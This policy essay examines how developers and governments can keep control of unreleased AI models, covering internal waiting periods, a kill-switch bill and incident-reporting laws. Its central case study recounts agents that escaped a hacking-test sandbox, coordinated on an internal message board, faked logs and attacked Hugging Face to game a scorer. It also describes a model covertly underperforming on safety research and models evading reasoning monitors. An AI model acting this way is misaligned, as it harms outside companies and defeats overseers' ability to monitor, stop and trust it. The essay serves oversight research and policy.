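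The commitment resembles Wang's proposal, but Wang wants time to test a model before staff rely on it, while Amodei mainly wants to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff could apparently still use the model for other work, such as writing ordinary software, so the commitment does not ensure that the model is tested before internal use. The company must also decide which work counts as capability research. Fixing a fault in the training code, for example, could make the next model both safer and stronger. Wang's rule avoids this problem by prohibiting everything except safety tests.

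Most criticism has been that a 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it lost control, and that no progress would happen during each wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do.

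In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimate that making researchers wait 14 days before using a new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

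Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

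These estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also measure only how much a wait slows progress. A 10-day wait that barely delayed superintelligence would still be worthwhile if testers used it to find a model corrupting training code.

Even a short wait can set a company back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days while its competitors did not could lose its entire lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) made a similar point about investor pressure when it compared the 14 days with the longer period Amodei recommends. These pressures are a good reason to require a long wait by law, but a weaker excuse for a short voluntary one at a company that considers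 the danger this serious.

### Brinton's public-first rule

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that AI companies be allowed to use a model for their own research and development only after they have released it to the public. Outsiders would then see every model used to build the next one. Brinton does not expect the rule to slow development enough by itself, but thinks it is clear, protects the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

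According to a METR chart of Anthropic's models, from late February to late September 2026 the models available to most Anthropic employees scored on average about 5 points higher on a capability index than the public ones. The gap is 5.4 points if the average includes the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, supports the idea for models that can automate most or all AI research. A model with bad aims could pass them on to its successor while working inside the company, so a check before public release might come too late. Giving a model to ordinary customers first is also less dangerous than first giving it access to the company's training systems. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on February 24 and had still not released it to the public four months later. Under Brinton's rule, the company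 could not have used it for AI research during those four months.

Some models, such as those that can help make a biological weapon, may be safer with a few supervised researchers than with the public. Early release would also let rivals use a strong model to speed up their own research. The essay accepts that future models may present a real trade-off, and that internal use can help a company find out whether a model is aligned.

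Brinton's rule would also give companies a bad incentive. They are eager to use their best model for research, and the fastest way to do so would be to declare it safe for everyone. Under Wang's waiting period, releasing a model early would not let a company use it for research any sooner. The waiting period is therefore the better rule for testing, preferably with a minimum closer to four weeks than to ten days. Brinton's idea would work better as a limit on how long a company can keep a research model from outside scrutiny, with an exception for models whose abilities are too dangerous to release.

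## Human control over experiments

Wang's waiting period would still allow safety tests, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI began during such a test. Someone therefore has to control the tests themselves, which means being able to set limits on what the model may do, supervise it, contain it and stop it.

A person has formal control over an experiment when they sign off on it, and effective control when they understand what is happening in time to change it and have the means to do so. Suppose an engineer approves a test on Monday, the model leaves its sandbox on Tuesday, and the engineer doesn't read the logs until Friday. The engineer has formal control all week but no effective control until Friday.

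### The four powers and how to prove them

A limit is a decision made in advance about what a model may do, with which tools and for how long. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set risk thresholds, and signatories of the EU code must define risk tiers, but these thresholds and tiers apply to a model as a whole. China's ethics measures come closer to covering individual experiments, because a committee must approve the plan of any project that needs review. Before each experiment, a developer could file a list of its permissions. An inspector could then compare the list with the logs to check that the developer kept to its limits.

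Supervision means that people follow what the model does, usually with software that alerts them to anything suspicious. Japan's 2017 controllability principle suggested such supervision. Chinese committees check whether a team has planned for continuous monitoring, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. A company's claim that it monitors its models is weaker evidence than figures on the share of experiments its monitors cover, how many planted tests the monitors catch, and how long a person takes to respond.

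The Hiroshima code calls on organisations that build advanced AI to test it in secure environments, and the Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased model weights. California and New York require large developers to follow their own written plans for internal risks, but neither state sets a minimum standard for sandboxes. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, therefore slightly overstated the gap by writing that no law governed the security of internal deployments. Developers can test a sandbox before an experiment by having outsiders and strong models attack it. Passing shows only that the sandbox held against those attackers, and the next model may be better at breaking out.

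Under the Seoul commitments and the EU code, developers should halt work on a model whose risks are too high, and China's measures let an ethics committee suspend a project. People can make these decisions in a meeting, but a company may also need to stop thousands of running copies at any hour. It can best prove that it can do so with an unannounced drill, in which an observer times how long it takes from the alarm until the last copy stops.

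### The July 2026 incident

ExploitGym, the test that went wrong, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. To measure full ability, it ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It tested agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to carry out long tasks. According to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test also included GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

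The first signs came weeks earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, on May 12, one agent left a note for others on an internal service that supplies software packages, asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately. On May 26, agents also reached the internet from experiments that should have had no such access. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but this did not lead to a company-wide response.

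On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The activity continued until it caused an outage of the service on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for the response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

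A day later agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

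Some agents recognised that this was wrong and declined to take part. Another paused because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had given any.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Booth wrote that it had also reported the attack to the police, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its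 role on July 21 and placed its review under the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported by July 23 that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and on July 25 the company ended all training and use of the model itself. Staff then found another checkpoint from the family, with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on August 26. OpenAI had limited the investigators' period of study. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted a large run two days later.

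### Which powers failed

All four powers failed to some degree, but in different ways.

| Power | What OpenAI had | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | A rule that these agents work alone and without open internet access | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents rarely gave up | More training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
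| Supervise | Software that read models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work | The software did not run on these evaluations | Mandatory monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Contain | A sandbox that the company had tested | Agents got out both before and after the July repairs | Stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network control |
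| Stop | On-call staff who could halt a run | They let it continue on June 27 | A duty to pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The limits would have been the easiest to improve. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A test of maximum ability needs few restrictions, but an instruction to leave outside companies alone would not have hidden how well a model could attack its assigned target. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell how clear the original instructions were.

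Experts disagree about whether better containment was possible. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before and that nobody could patch every weakness a creative AI might use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, argued that this sandbox was never sealed, because it connected to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems. Khlaaf's criticism is fair for a hacking test, where convenience should matter less than in ordinary coding work. But if even a well-built sandbox may fail to contain the next model, a developer has to rely more on the other three powers.

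Supervision was the most serious failure because it missed the most chances to prevent the breach. Forty-six days passed between the first unintended internet access on May 26 and the intrusion on July 11. During that time, three groups of staff each saw part of the problem, but nobody combined what they had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasised these missed signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors for its review.

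On June 27, people with the authority to act considered the evidence and let the run continue. This is the clearest example of control that was formal but not effective. Their mistake is understandable, because a hacking test presumably sets off security alerts even when it goes well. Under the 30-minute rule, staff need a reason to continue a run, whereas before they needed a reason to stop it. The June responders had traced the alert to real activity, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe, a classification the company makes itself.

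OpenAI was better at stopping its models than at deciding when to do so, but it missed one checkpoint until July 29. A company without a complete list of a model's running copies cannot be sure that it has stopped them all. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and drawing up rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. The rules on restarts could be more important, because the evaluations that led to the attack were running again two days after the July 5 alert.

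Other developers have had similar failures. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered after the model emailed a researcher. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. The July incident was much larger than the earlier ones, but several companies have the same weaknesses.

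### When AI does the research

People still designed the ExploitGym runs and chose when to start them, but AI systems now do more of this kind of work and help to check it. METR's investigators had to leave much of their analysis of the July attack to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", because the transcripts were too long for three people to read.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human. According to 虎嗅网, the company counted a request to add code as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. As of September, AI had completed 91.3% of the code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests were fully autonomous.

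This figure measures how often people stepped in, which is weak evidence of effective control. An engineer can type "the test still fails, try again" three times without understanding the change, while a change that took only one instruction may have been reviewed carefully at the end. The number of changes a person read in full, and the number of faults that person found, would be more informative.

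Careful review becomes harder to sustain as output grows. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one person can do 24 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 changes a day would need about 42 reviewers who did nothing else. A company can hire that many reviewers, check only the riskiest changes, or have another model do the checking. The last option is the cheapest, but people then need to make sure the checking model is reliable.

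In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. In this process, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), people will continue to oversee the process. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from October 13 to November 18. Teams presumably developed them in parallel, but the same few senior people may have had to judge all four.

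According to the article in 虎嗅网, a runaway process is less of a worry because training takes months and new data centres take years. Those delays give people time to decide whether to train a model, but they don't help during an experiment. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the evaluations resumed.

A model can also damage research without leaving its sandbox. OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). After staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, the company tested the model on matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

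OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble many people. The company thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Hidden poor work is worse for human control than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a refusal can explain the purpose or do the task by hand, while one who gets a bad result may abandon a good safety idea, thinking it does not work.

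Neither a sandbox nor a stop button helps here, because nothing alarming happens. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the problem. The comparison between matched tasks revealed the gap, and a developer could supervise its research models this way by regularly giving them pairs of equally hard tasks on different subjects. OpenAI saw the gap grow during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause.

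Astra also presents a trade-off between good behaviour and easy supervision. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the public product's safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI reports in its safety overview that when testers told Astra-class models to evade the software that reads their reasoning, the models could do so. Much of the company's response to the July incident depends on that software. Astra's result is encouraging, but a good score on a test based on a past incident does not justify relying less on people who can check what the model did.

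Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is met if the company observes or expects a dramatic speed-up. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Acting on a forecast makes sense for this risk because once the speed-up shows in the data, people already have less time for each decision. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation, so they could not tell if another company delayed declaring one. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives staff some time, but they gain effective control only if they use it to understand the model.

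### A legal power to stop

In all these cases, the person who decides whether to stop works for the company that wants the results. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the federal government a say in that decision. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

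The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power to develop it cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents.

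If such an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to the department would not suspend the order. Roll Call (2026) reported maximum fines of $2 million a day for lacking the required ability and $20 million a day for defying an order.

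The bill probably would not have applied to the July incident, because it let the government issue an order only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. The Office of Ted Lieu nevertheless said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind the incident. Timing may explain the mismatch, since *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

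The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing "in a controlled environment". One could argue that the agents' activity no longer fit this definition once they were inside another company's servers, because they had left any controlled environment. But OpenAI's lawyers would surely point out that "other structured testing" carries no such condition.

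A second difficulty is whether the bill covers unreleased models. On Broadband Breakfast's reading, it covers only systems that a company offers to others. On a wider reading, a company that qualifies because of one product must be able to shut down all its systems above the cost threshold, including internal ones. The list of required abilities also omits stopping a training run, although "shut down" might be broad enough to include it. Congress could settle all three points by limiting the exemption to tests that stay within their test environment, naming internal models in the bill, and adding training runs to the list.

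Even under an amended bill, a government order could not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, a week after it ended, and the department would have learned of it even later. The duty to keep a working means of shutdown is therefore more useful for experiments than the emergency power, especially if the rules also require drills. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might be a better place for a drill requirement.

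Other proposals rely more on limits than on stop orders. Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would let an agency delay research with a new model before anything had gone wrong. Sam Altman has called for a gradually rising ceiling on the intelligence of the most advanced systems, 虎嗅网 reported. Either could prevent an accident when a stop order would come too late, but officials would have to judge a model's danger in advance.

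### Objections to a stop order

Critics often describe the kill switch as a security hole. It would be an attractive target for attackers because it could turn off every copy of a widely used model, and the company would have to protect it as carefully as the model's weights. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises the concern in its title. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch with a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers found a flaw in that access system a year later. The comparison is weak because the bill requires the company to hold the switch and gives the government no remote access.

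Cost is a more ordinary concern. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warns that developers may find a shutdown mechanism hard to build, and OpenAI has said that its own repairs caused significant costs and delays to its research. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects companies that can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win more customers. That may be optimistic for released products, but the extra cost for experiments should be small, because OpenAI is already building most of what such a rule would require and the revenue test exempts small laboratories.

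A government could also abuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it. CyberScoop objects that the bill leaves the responsible agency too much discretion over what counts as a risk. The sponsors answer that the response must match the severity of the incident, and the bill requires a report to Congress after each order. These safeguards are not quite enough, because the bill treats a company's request as refused if the Secretary fails to answer within five days, and it sets no expiry date for orders. If orders lapsed after two weeks unless officials renewed them with written reasons, they would still work in an emergency and would be harder to misuse.

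False alarms are a problem for both companies and governments. Suppose ten of 100,000 agents are doing something dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless agents. About 100 of its 109 alerts would be false. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right about 92% of the time but would miss all nine dangerous agents the monitor had caught.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive the pause would be. Pausing an evaluation for an afternoon wastes some computing time and inconveniences a few researchers. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on could do serious harm, so officials should need much better evidence before doing so. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is about right for an experiment but would be far too strict for a public service.

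Finally, foreign competitors would not have to obey an American order, so a long halt could help them. But stopping one experiment takes away little of a company's lead. OpenAI paused training after the July incident and still released Astra in early September. CyberScoop worries that foreign governments may avoid American agents if Washington can have them shut down. Those governments already have reason to worry, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. A statute with defined triggers and a right of appeal would be more predictable than that, and an unreleased model has no foreign customers.

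## What developers must report about unreleased models

A government can order a company to stop an experiment only if someone tells the government that the experiment has gone wrong. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face more than seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs of trouble. According to state officials, California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

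That law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and signatories of the EU's code of practice already have to report to the AI Office. All three require developers to describe in writing the risks of the models they cover, but they differ in what developers must report, how quickly, and who can read it.

### California's public plan and private reports

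Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework covers the standards the company follows, independent assessments, internal governance, security for unreleased model weights, and incident response. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

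Before releasing a new or modified model, the company must also publish a transparency report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. This requirement doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company, so the public can read the general plan but nothing about that model.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on the Cal OES website. The provision does not entitle the office to the test results behind the summary.

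Frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, according to the section of the law reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not include the cause, the logs or the repairs. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face's staff could have sent one, but Cal OES only has to review those from developers.

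The public sees almost none of this because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

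### Faster reports in New York and fuller ones in the EU

An incident report under the RAISE Act has the same four parts as one in California, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. The report is due within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It is due within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk.

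New York's legislature and governor also negotiated over when the 72 hours begin. In the version the legislature first passed, they began when the developer learned of an incident or knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, according to Mondaq. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. This spares a company from reporting every suspicion, but it also gives the company a reason to investigate slowly, because the company decides when it has determined that an incident occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules, so it may be able to limit how long a company takes to decide.

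Signatories of the EU code have to tell the AI Office more about each model. According to Delaney and colleagues, they must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe all their security measures. The description of how the model is used would be especially useful for a model that writes training code, and neither American law is as specific on this point. But as Pistillo's analysis showed, lawyers can still dispute whether the EU duties apply to a model that never goes on sale.

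The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on severity. Fines for breaching the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than California's fines.

### The deadlines applied to July 2026

OpenAI's staff discovered in stages what their agents were doing. The table shows the deadline that would follow from each stage if the event qualified and that stage counted as discovery. The New York dates are hypothetical because the act was not in force.

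| What staff knew | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 2 to 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 31: agents had reached the internet from closed experiments | June 15 | June 3 | June 2 to June 15 |
| June 27: agents were using an internal service as a route to other systems | July 12 | June 30 | June 29 to July 12 |
| July 5: someone had administrator-level control of that service | July 20 | July 8 | July 7 to July 20 |
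| July 20: the agents held Hugging Face credentials | August 4 | July 23 | July 22 to August 4 |

If the reporting period began on July 20, OpenAI's public statement the next day came before every deadline. If it began in late May, a report to California would have been due almost four weeks before the main attack started on July 11. If it began on June 27, California's deadline fell during the attack, while New York's would have given officials 11 days' warning.

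Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

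An official who wanted a report could have argued for one under SB 53. One branch of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deceiving OpenAI.

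The catastrophic risk requirement is harder to meet. Fortune (2026) summarises such a risk as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The state would have had to connect agents cheating on a test with harm on that scale. Snow's reading is therefore defensible, though others are possible.

RAISE would probably give the same result today, because the amendments brought its main definitions closer to California's. The original New York bill was broader. According to Mondaq, its definition of a "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. That wording fits the July incident fairly well, but New York dropped it a few months before the incident happened.

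The EU code is the most likely of the three to cover the incident, since Herbosch considers it reportable under the AI Act. The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already releasing, so the rules on unreleased models do not alone determine whether it had to be reported. No public record shows whether the AI Office received a report. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without naming them.

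Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but less convincing for an AI system that leaves its test environment and attacks another company, because a law meant to give early warning of catastrophe should not require deaths first. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener is defending his own bill, but SB 53's narrower threshold was part of the compromise that followed the veto.

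The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, recommends wider incident reporting and standards set by the state. The legislature has not yet enacted these recommendations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack. OpenAI suggested, for example, monitoring the most capable models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development. Both would help, but Cal OES would learn nothing from better monitoring unless the company also had to report what it found.

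### A common format for risk reports

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. Regulators could find a weakness earlier from the regular summaries of internal risk, if those contained enough detail. In April 2026, Delaney, Maheshwari and three colleagues proposed a single reporting format that a developer could use for California, New York and the EU. The format is voluntary and goes beyond the legal minimum in all three places.

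The format covers two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an insider who misuses, steals or sabotages a model. For each, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities needed to do harm without being caught, motive is the inclination to do it, and opportunity is the chance to do it given the permissions, access controls and monitoring in place.

The developer then builds a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that internal use is acceptably safe. To do this, it compares the internal model with public ones and argues that internal use adds no meaningful extra risk, but it does not have to show that the risk is zero. This comparison is a sensible test of the risk from an insider who wants help with a weapon, because that person could otherwise use a public model. It is a weaker test of the risk from a model with access to the training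 code, since no public model has that access.

| | A misbehaving model | A malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research and hacking tests; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when the model appears to be unobserved; cases of cheating on tasks | Background checks; breaches of security rules |
| Opportunity | Permissions; the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | Number of people at each level of access; logging; approval by several people |

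Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments from opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly attacks its own controls. In the long run they expect motive to matter most, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

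The format also specifies when to report. It covers any system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change or a serious incident undermines the existing safety case, the developer sends an update within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up. This rule would cover a strong model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, which SB 53's definition excludes. It would also have covered the July incident, because it does not depend on whether anyone died. But 14 days after the June 27 alert is July 11, so the report would still have come too late unless OpenAI had sent it early or counted from May.

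A developer can fill in such a format without telling the regulator anything. In the next table, all the entries and figures are invented.

| Subject | An empty entry | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | We use advanced monitoring and found no significant problems. | Monitors covered 91% of agent sessions but no cybersecurity tests. They caught 164 of 200 planted sabotage attempts and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 800. |
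| Access | Only authorised staff can use the model. | 46 people can use the version without safeguards, up from 19 last quarter. Eleven are contractors. |
| Behaviour | The model is well aligned. | In 1,000 trials where it seemed unobserved, the model tampered with its score seven times. It may have recognised a third of the trials as tests. |

The useful entries let a reader ask why the monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests, or why access more than doubled. OpenAI had that monitoring gap in July. A second-quarter report that disclosed it might have reached the state before the attack, though someone would have had to read the report and act within days.

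Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, acknowledge uncertainty, and explain omissions. They describe a real disclosure that comes close, in which Anthropic reported that it had accidentally trained models, at least twice, in a way that rewarded or penalised their written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. Mythos Preview was among the affected models, and Anthropic said it did not know how far the error had changed that model's reasoning. A regulator could use this specific, unflattering admission to decide how much to trust monitoring based on the model's written reasoning.

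The format covers only deliberate misbehaviour, not ordinary errors. It would probably exclude the goblin habit that passed from one OpenAI model to the next through training, as well as a similar fault in how a model writes security code.

### What companies have actually reported

Very little is public about the filings under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". This is hard to check because the secrecy rules prevent journalists from using records requests to find out whether a company has sent its summaries.

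The published frameworks are easier to check, and the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has compared OpenAI's conduct with OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The company then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. It did publish assessments under its separate Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

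OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case the dispute is about whether it also had to publish them. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Both complaints concern released models, and an outsider could not have made a similar comparison for a model used only internally.

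The authorities have mostly had to ask for information about the July incident. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes a demand from 15 states. On October 2, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had issued the company an investigative subpoena for details about its models' security. Bonta sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that its poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) also reports that the state blames a lack of safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over far more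 than a quarterly summary, but only long after the event.

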